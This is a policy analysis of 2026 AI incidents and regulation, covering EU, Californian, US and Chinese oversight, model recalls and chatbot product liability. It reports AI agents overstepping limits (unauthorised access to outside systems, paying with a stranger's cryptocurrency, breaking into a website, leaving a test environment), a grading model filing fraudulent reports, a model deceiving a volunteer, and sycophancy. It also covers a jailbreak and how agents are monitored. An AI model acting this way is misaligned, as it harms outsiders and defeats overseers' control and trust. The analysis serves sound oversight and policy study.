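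The Medicare breach was one of many. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, a model under test paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency, and OpenAI didn't discover this until more than two months later. In another, an AI assigned to grade other models' work tried to file fraudulent reports on its findings.

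Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases in which a model had accessed outside systems without authorisation. A fourth case, from January, was in a set of records that this search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million records, that found nothing else as serious. In all four cases the model had been told it was in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had left it connected to the real internet.

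OpenAI's testing partner Irregular had a similar accident. OpenAI reported in August that the invented name of a target in one of Irregular's exercises happened to match a real website, and that an OpenAI model broke into the site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Accidents like these are stronger evidence of careless testing than of a model's aims, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the website's owners.

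How a company labels an event partly determines what the public hears about it. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, although some employees said they had known for weeks. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI had treated the case as misalignment rather than a security incident, and had no settled practice for disclosing misalignment.

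In September, OpenAI adopted a process for disclosing safety incidents. Any employee can now flag a case, and the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve outsiders, take longer. The cases that affect other people most are therefore the slowest to be published, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, quote an OpenAI researcher who points out that the industry has no common standard for such disclosures.

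### Does European law reach these events?

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market. On a plain reading, the Act therefore does not cover OpenAI's internal research model or anything it did in July.

The exclusion ends when a model goes on the market, so it does not cover further testing of a released model like GPT-5.6 Sol, if that model was on sale in Europe at the time. Whether it covers testing of Mythos 5 is less clear, because supplying a model by invitation, even for free, can count as placing it on the market if some of those invited are in the EU. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. That definition fits a planned trial of a recruitment tool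 in a real company better than an experiment in which an agent reached the internet by accident.

By contrast, signatories of the Code of Practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to assess and limit systemic risks over a model's whole life, including its development before release. Loss of control is one of the four risks they must always consider. An attack on another company's live servers would plausibly fall under the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

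However, a voluntary code cannot widen the law it is meant to explain. The code and the law are easiest to reconcile for a model that eventually goes on sale. Once the model is released, its developer must be able to show that it managed the risks during development. If the developer never releases the model, those duties never take effect.

The Commission has two ways to narrow this gap. Its guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model, so the developer's duties for a released model would also cover a research version of it. OpenAI describes its research model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not settle whether the two came from the same run. The Commission could also rely on a recital in the Act that exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product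 or service and do not affect people's rights. This implies that a model used for essential work on a product might be covered even if no customer uses it. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, so a developer could contest this reading.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. OpenAI had published the post a day after it traced the attack to its models, well within five days. The complaint is therefore stronger as a criticism of a system in which officials learn of incidents at the same time as the public than as an accusation that OpenAI missed a deadline.

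### Does California's law?

California's SB 53 has no exclusion for research, and its rules on safety frameworks and confidential risk summaries cover internal use. Its definition of a reportable incident is much narrower. A loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured, which did not happen in any of these cases. Deception can count without an injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer. Mythos 5 deceived a software volunteer, so this provision would not apply. Nothing published about the Medicare breach suggests it would apply there either.

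The Hugging Face incident comes closest to being reportable. California's reporting rule excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI designed its test to provoke attacks on particular pieces of software, not on the company's own controls. A prosecutor would still have to show that breaking through those controls was "deceptive" and raised the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" about loss of control would help to show the increased risk. Even so, a developer could have had all three of this summer's main incidents and reasonably believed it had nothing to report.

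Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, although its government plans to introduce one in 2027. The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review.

### Is release the wrong trigger?

Critics of the present laws can now cite real incidents. Developers often use a model internally before they sell it, with weaker safeguards and fewer people watching. A rule that begins at release does not cover that period, or a model like OpenAI's research prototype at any stage. AISI, which has no commercial interest in the matter, concluded from the summer's incidents that harm may arise when capable agents act beyond their instructions in internal or privileged-access settings, as well as when people misuse public models.

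The usual defence of starting product law at sale is that a sale exposes people who cannot inspect the product and did not choose its design. Officials can also see and date a sale, whereas developers start and stop experiments all the time. If every experiment needed permission, companies would run fewer of them, including the tests that uncover dangerous abilities. Other law already protects outsiders. For example, a company can sue for negligence if an AI agent damages its systems. Fried and Sabin also report that many security experts think basic precautions would have prevented these incidents, which suggests a need for better computer security rather than a new AI licensing system.

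The point about experiments is a good objection to approving each one, but lighter duties could still start earlier. US drug law starts at the first human trials, without putting an inspector in every laboratory. The equivalent for AI might be when a developer gives a capable model tools and a possible route to the internet, especially with its safeguards off. The law could then require the developer to monitor the model as it runs and tell anyone it harms. OpenAI has since adopted much of this voluntarily. It requires monitoring of all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alarm is false.

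Negligence law is a limited substitute for an early duty to notify, because victims can sue only if they find out who harmed them. Services Australia, for example, did not know for 83 days that it had grounds for complaint. A duty to notify would also impose little burden in the great majority of experiments, where nothing goes wrong.

The evidence supports adding an earlier trigger for monitoring and notification, but not moving every duty to that earlier point. Known harm from these incidents was limited, and a released product can reach hundreds of millions of people.

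### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It could also encourage anger or impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) that the update's automated test results looked good and that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to release the update. It had also begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have rewarded flattery.

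OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company agreed that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day, far less time than a car maker would need to recall half a billion cars.

| Incident | Status of the model | Time until developer or tester noticed | How those affected found out |
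|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Public product | About 2 days | They saw it for themselves |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Internal agent | Up to 54 days | An email from OpenAI after 83 days |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Mostly an internal research model | About 9 days | Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI's alarm |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | Invitation-only model in an outside test | 3 days | AISI and GitHub told them |

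Four famous cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Millions of people notice when a public chatbot misbehaves in an obvious way, whereas detecting similar behavior by an internal agent depends on the company's own monitoring, unless the victim notices first.

The GPT-4o case also shows that monitoring after release can miss subtler problems. People noticed the flattery because it was absurd. A milder version might have pleased them and earned better ratings. Lawsuits now allege that chatbot behaviour that no company rolled back has seriously harmed users. Withdrawing a model can also be unpopular, which is rarely true of recalling a car with faulty brakes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

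### What incident databases can count

Researchers have tried to collect such cases systematically in the AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies mainly on news reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that journalists paid more attention. If use had doubled that year, recorded incidents per unit of use would have fallen by 22%. The database doesn't include the data on use needed to calculate such a rate, which NHTSA's investigators have.

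The choice of sources can distort a list even more. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, most of which its compilers believe happened in real use. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's system cards, 13 of them from the card for a single model, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic more likely has more cases on the list because it had described more in enough detail to include than because its agents misbehave more often. A public ranking based on such a list would penalize the companies that disclose most.

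These lists are more useful for learning what can go wrong than how often it does. Even learning what can go wrong requires more detail than a news story usually contains. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) considers how an agent's tools, its written reasoning and the way its developer trained it can help explain a failure. Normally, only the developer or whoever runs the model has records of these.

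Companies can also look for failures in the use of their own products. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that uses one model to check users' responses to another for signs that the second model did something wrong. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. It should work well when a coding tool deletes a file, because the user will object, but badly when a chatbot tells people what they want to hear, because they have little reason to object.

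Monitoring can sometimes stop harm as it happens. OpenAI now reviews the reasoning and actions of some hosted agents while they work and can halt a conversation. In its guide for developers, OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and that automatic stopping depends on how a customer's software connects to the model. Companies that build on the model still need their own checks, such as having a person approve important actions.

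### What a recall can reach

A developer can withdraw a hosted model even before the fault is clear. In July, OpenAI paused an unreleased model because it had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In June, Anthropic disabled two models for all customers worldwide after a government order.

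Khawam (2026) emphasises in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer no longer has that control once it has published a model's weights. It can still take down the download page, publish a corrected version and warn users. Websites that host copies can delete them, and cloud companies can stop offering the model, but neither they nor the developer can remove copies from other people's computers.

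How much harm a partial recall prevents depends on the fault. Suppose clinics use an open-weight model that sometimes gives wrong doses for a medicine. If 67% of them install the corrected version, about the completion rate for American car recalls, the harm should fall by roughly two thirds. Clinics want the right dose, so a notice would achieve much of what a recall would. But if the fault is that the model helps people break into computer networks, the users who cause the harm are the ones who will keep the old version, so a recall that reached 99% of users might prevent almost none of it.

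After release, outsiders can study and repair an open-weight model without waiting for the developer, and a hospital can keep using a version it has tested without worrying that a supplier will change it. These advantages over hosted models mostly help with accidents and do little against deliberate misuse.

OpenAI expects open-source models to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face intrusion. In that incident, a company had turned off the safeguards on its own model, and it could turn them back on, start monitoring the model and restrict access to it. With an open-weight model of the same ability, each person who downloads it would make those choices for their own copy.

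## Government review before release in the United States and China

In June 2026 the US government forced one company to withdraw a frontier model and persuaded another to hold one back, although no American law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. China does require approval, and its internet regulator has applied the rule to public chatbots since 2023. The two countries are the clearest working examples of government review of general-purpose models.

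### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the American order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Since the threshold is classified, outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently. The threshold also concerns only cyber ability, so a model would not meet it by being dangerous in another way, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

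The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building will be covered. If so, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose.

The order's 30-day window comes before release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, officials could have it from 30 January, 61 days before the public does. The law firm Fenwick makes the same point in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

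An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Politico reported that Trump had planned to sign that version on 21 May but rejected it after speaking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser (summarised in LaCasse, *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*). Sacks wanted few restrictions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter ones, and a third group favoured the voluntary early look that the final order adopted. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right".

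Section 3(c), which is meant to reassure companies, provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact and prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under another law without breaching the order, and it did so ten days later.

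### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted, invitation-only version, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

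At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department saying that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models down for everyone, including American customers.

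Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

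Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists eight less capable models, from three developers, that could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they could not already get from other models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but Amazon and the government also had Amazon's report and could check the claim.

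The Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies on 26 June (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, though some accounts, including Rasser's, date the restoration to 30 June. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before it was shut down for nearly three weeks.

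By the time it came back, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to the company, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often than before during ordinary programming.

Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Within days of the launch, researchers at another company found the jailbreak that led to the shutdown. The earlier testing still had value, because testers were looking mainly for a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities, and found none. But a government that reviews a model before release also needs a good way to respond to problems discovered afterwards.

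### Does using a chatbot count as an export?

American export law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A letter covering all foreigners was unprecedented.

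The main dispute is over what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting. Suppose an Indian engineer working in California on a temporary visa asks Fable 5 to fix a bug. Under the rules on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to her counts as sending it to India. If Anthropic gave her the model's weights, that would probably be a release. But she only types a question and reads an answer, and the weights stay on the company's servers.

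Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's case weak on this point. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it.

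Commerce's best reply is that a rival could obtain some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. That would be a reason to restrict customers who send suspiciously large numbers of requests, but a much less convincing reason to cut off the engineer with one bug.

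The provisions that Commerce cited also fit poorly. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter applied to citizens of every foreign country and did not identify a military use. Another lets the government put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision suits a new AI model better, but Commerce would still have to show there was an export to control.

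Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court to cancel the order, claiming that the shutdown was doing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion also cited the principle that Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide questions of major economic importance.

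No judge ruled on these questions. The case was dismissed after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An article in Just Security had argued that the courts would immediately block any compulsory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. But the order in June lasted less than three weeks, too short a time for a court to rule on it. The government could use the same power again, and a company facing a similar letter would have no precedent to rely on.

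### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" ability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

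OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave about 20 companies access to the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the testers' questions. The company released the model to the public on 9 July.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. The company seems to have thought cooperating was the quickest way to a full launch. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026).

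This intervention was milder than the one against Anthropic because it was a request, some customers had access throughout, and nobody lost a product they were already using. It also resembled the staged release that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, but in their economic model the regulator learns from what the first users do with the product. There is no public information on whether officials learned anything from those 20 companies in less than two weeks.

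### A voluntary framework or a licence?

Officials finished the framework in early August and presented it to AI companies at the White House. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that they did not publish it. Conner listed some of the basic questions this leaves open in an October article for Lawfare, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may still share their models with other governments. The question about sharing matters to UK AISI because its tests depend on early access to American models.

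Conner called the result a de facto licensing system. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. He thinks these steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does. OpenAI could have refused the request about GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models.

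People on the right have reached the same conclusion. When Trump signed the order, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, predicted that it would in practice create an involuntary approval system. The writer argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the events of June had proved this correct.

The administration denies that companies need its permission to release models. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the order's licensing clause and said any testing or meetings were voluntary.

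Lutnick described the Anthropic case differently, writing in a post when the controls ended that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

Conner's description fits the Anthropic case almost exactly, since Commerce told the company it needed a licence. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI was under pressure to wait but had no legal duty to do so and faced no stated penalty for releasing the model. A true licensing system would also cover every developer in the same position, but the administration's framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The omission is odd if the aim is to prevent misuse, since nobody can recall published weights. The reason is probably practical, as many of the most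 capable open models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to volunteer for an American review.

Conner's strongest argument is about secrecy. He gives the example of a government naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the framework is unpublished and the list of partners is secret, so the public might not find out if it did.

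Anthropic's relations with the administration added to suspicion about the export order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That ruling did not concern the export order, and Conner himself accepts that the action against the two models may have been legitimate. Commerce could have addressed the suspicion by publishing its reasons in June.

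### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments are voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

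The companies agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Control standards and reviews by company boards are due in January. The auditors will therefore start before the standards they could use to judge a company are due, so they may spend most of their first weeks learning how each company works.

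These audits, like the company-wide assessments METR favours, could cover how a company monitors its internal agents. Their effectiveness will depend on what the auditors may see, whether they can publish their findings, and what happens when they find a problem. A company that pays its own auditor can also choose a lenient one, a risk the Illinois audit law tries to limit.

### Rasser's proposal for a review agency

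Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, thinks things went wrong in June because officials could only do nothing or switch off both models worldwide. He wants Congress to create an agency to review frontier models and, separately, to give the government a narrow legal power to act on the agency's findings. Officials would need the power to avoid resorting to export law again, and the agency to ensure that claims are checked before they act on them.

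Under his plan, a developer would submit a frontier model for a 30-day review before release. Outside evaluators would check the results, and the agency would publish written findings, with a classified version where necessary. If someone reported an urgent threat after release, the agency would have 72 hours to test the claim and could then issue a temporary order. The agency would have to justify the order in writing within 30 days or let it lapse, and the developer could challenge it in court.

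Rasser also matches the remedy to the danger:

| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A fix, and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who would misuse the model | Release on conditions, to fewer users, with better records of use |
| A highly dangerous ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer improves the safeguards |
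| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, Fable 5 belonged in the first row and would have stayed on sale while the company trained its new classifier. Officials with evidence of something worse could have justified a stricter remedy, but they would have had to put that evidence in writing. Either way, customers would have had an explanation within weeks.

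Three days is very little time to assess a model, but Rasser points out that the agency would only have to check one specific claim, using what it had already learned from the earlier review. Amazon's report made such a claim, and a tester could have checked it by running the same prompts on Fable 5 and older models and comparing the answers, essentially as Anthropic did afterwards.

The 30-day review is harder to defend by pointing to the events of June, because officials had access to Fable 5 before its launch and the jailbreak still came as a surprise. Rasser argues that the review would add little delay because most of it would run alongside tests that developers already do. That is plausible for large companies, but a newcomer without its own testers would be delayed more.

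Such an agency would also need many more people. CAISI, which Rasser would use as its technical core, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year. If five developers each submitted six models a year, there would be 30 reviews of 30 days each. Two or three would be under way at any time, and CAISI's current staff could assign about 12 people to each if they did no other work.

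A missed deadline could make the requirement ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a rival proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model but give it no power to block one. A developer could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time, so the rule would constrain developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with them. Rasser's emergency orders would also lapse if time ran out. These time limits protect companies from a slow agency, but Congress would have to fund enough staff to protect the public as well.

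Opponents say the companies or the president would end up controlling such an agency. Rasser answers that capture already happened in June, when one company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown of another company's product with no independent check. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms and fund it with public money instead of industry fees. These protections are sensible, though a determined president might still pressure the staff.

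### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Any company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most chatbots for the general public. The rules don't apply to research, internal use or services not offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not have covered the internal agents behind this summer's incidents either.

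The developer tests its own model or hires someone to do it, then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which passes the file on to the national one. Officials also put questions to the model themselves. A company that builds an app on a model that another company has already filed goes through a simpler registration, so most of the checking happens once, when the developer files the model.

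China formally requires a filing rather than a licence, but a company can't open its service to the public until the regulator accepts the filing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calls this a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what content those products may produce. It warns that American review could become similar, since a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety.

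Unlike the United States, China publishes the requirements a model has to meet. The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups. Seventeen concern prohibited content, such as discrimination and calls to overthrow the state. The others include infringing people's rights, breaking commercial rules and giving unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

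| Test | Smallest sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, across all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The third test stops a developer from passing the second with a model that refuses everything. It includes questions about Chinese politics and history, so a model can also fail by avoiding those subjects. The pass marks are not especially strict. A model could pass the first test with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and could pass the second after answering 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse.

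These tests suit a regulator mainly worried about what a chatbot tells the public, but they do not measure the abilities that alarmed American officials in June. No one has to test whether the model can break into a simulated network, so a model that is very capable at hacking could pass if its answers on political topics were acceptable. Chinese standards bodies have discussed weapons and loss of control in a separate, non-binding framework published in September 2025.

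Filing can be slow. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The staff asked people at other companies what might be wrong, made changes and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. The published pass marks evidently did not cover everything the officials wanted.

China's regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, and the total more than doubled over the next year. Requiring approval has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing chatbots, but nobody can count the products that companies dropped or made blander to get approved.

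China tightened its rules again in 2026. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, mentions AI for the first time, calls for closer monitoring of its risks and raises the maximum fines for breaches of network security. In December 2025 the regulator also published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which would require a provider to carry out a further assessment when its service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A threshold like this adds a second check when many more people could be harmed, and officials don't have to predict which new products will become popular.

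### Speed, openness and proportion

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | Public chatbots in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release | Before release |
| Time lost | Nearly three weeks with no access | 13 days of limited access | Often months |
| Published test criteria | None | None | National standard with pass marks |
| Published results | Anthropic's account only | None from the government | A list of accepted services |
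| Who had to wait | Everyone | All but about 20 companies | The whole public |

American officials moved much faster than Chinese ones and concentrated on a few models with unusual abilities. They were faster partly because they had no procedure to follow, which also left companies guessing about the standard and customers without an explanation. The Chinese system applies to far more products, including many that pose little danger, but developers know which questions to prepare for. A government could combine the better features of both systems by publishing its criteria and applying them only to the most capable models. It would have to keep some details of tests for cyberattacks or weapons secret, since they could help an attacker, but it could usually publish the pass mark and the reasons for a decision.

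Neither country's experience is enough to determine whether review makes models safer. Serious attacks are rare, so a few months without one after a release are weak evidence of safety. If each unreviewed model had a 2% chance of leading to a disaster, there would still be a 96% chance that two such models both proved harmless. The same result after a review would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the review had helped.

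The changes made after each review also provide little evidence of whether the models became safer. Anthropic's new classifier blocks one technique, which the company says gave attackers nothing new. Altman mentioned many changes to GPT-5.6, but outsiders don't know what they were, so they can't judge how much safer the model became. In China, a higher refusal rate may mean better protection for users or more thorough censorship, and the published figures do not separate the two.

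Both American models were also involved in serious incidents in July, soon after the government's tests: GPT-5.6 Sol at Hugging Face and Mythos 5 in UK AISI's exercise. Both incidents happened in testing with safeguards turned off, while officials had been examining whether outsiders could misuse the released versions. The incidents therefore don't prove that the reviewers did poor work, but a review that ends with permission to launch covers only part of what a model may do.

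Rasser reports that CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations. If CAISI published how many serious flaws it found in each model and how many the developer fixed before release, researchers could begin to estimate what these reviews achieve, even if the details of the flaws stayed secret.

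## Product-liability law and the lawsuits over chatbots

People are suing AI companies over long private conversations with chatbots that they say ended in suicide, psychosis or violence. The officials who examined GPT-5.6 in June were mainly worried about cyberattacks, and a review like theirs would probably miss these harms. Many of the plaintiffs rely on product-liability law. Courts apply it after a product is released, but it also gives companies a reason to fix faults beforehand.

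### Three kinds of defect

American product liability is mostly state law, and most states recognise the same three kinds of defect.

| Defect | What the court asks | A toaster | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Does this unit depart from the maker's own design? | A wire came loose at the factory | A faulty update turns off a filter that the developer meant to keep on |
| Design | Could a reasonable alternative design have reduced a foreseeable risk? | The model has no switch to cut the power when bread jams | The chatbot will discuss suicide with a teenager for hours |
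| Warning | Could a reasonable warning have reduced the risk? | The leaflet does not mention curtains | Nobody tells parents that safeguards can weaken in long conversations |

Manufacturing defects matter least for AI because every user of a version gets the same software. The *First Amended Complaint* in Raine v. OpenAI, the best-known suit against the company, alleges design and warning defects, each under both strict liability and negligence.

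Courts often judge a design by a risk-utility test, which compares the harm a safer design would have prevented with what that design would have cost. Suppose the alternative lowers the chance of an accident from p to p′, the accident causes harm h, and the alternative costs c, including any loss of usefulness. The original design fails the test if

(p − p′) × h > c

If a $1 switch cuts the chance of a $50,000 kitchen fire from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000, it prevents $2 of expected harm per toaster, so a toaster without it is defective.

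In many states the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. California, where most of the chatbot suits are, makes it easier for plaintiffs. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is the theory that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) finds in Raine. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The first test applies only where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but it's debatable whether they have settled expectations about what a chatbot should do in a crisis.

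### What would a safer language model look like?

An engineer can draw the switch that a toaster lacks, but a safer set of model weights is much harder to specify because nobody chose the numbers one by one. A plaintiff who argued that OpenAI should have trained its model differently might need to train another model to prove it, and the new model could be worse in other ways.

Plaintiffs therefore concentrate on the parts around the model. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) says they increasingly target guardrails, default settings, escalation procedures and marketing, so that the case looks like a dispute about a defective product rather than content. A court can understand these parts, and a developer can change them cheaply. An earlier version of the same model could also serve as the alternative design. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it showed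 that a less flattering version was available.

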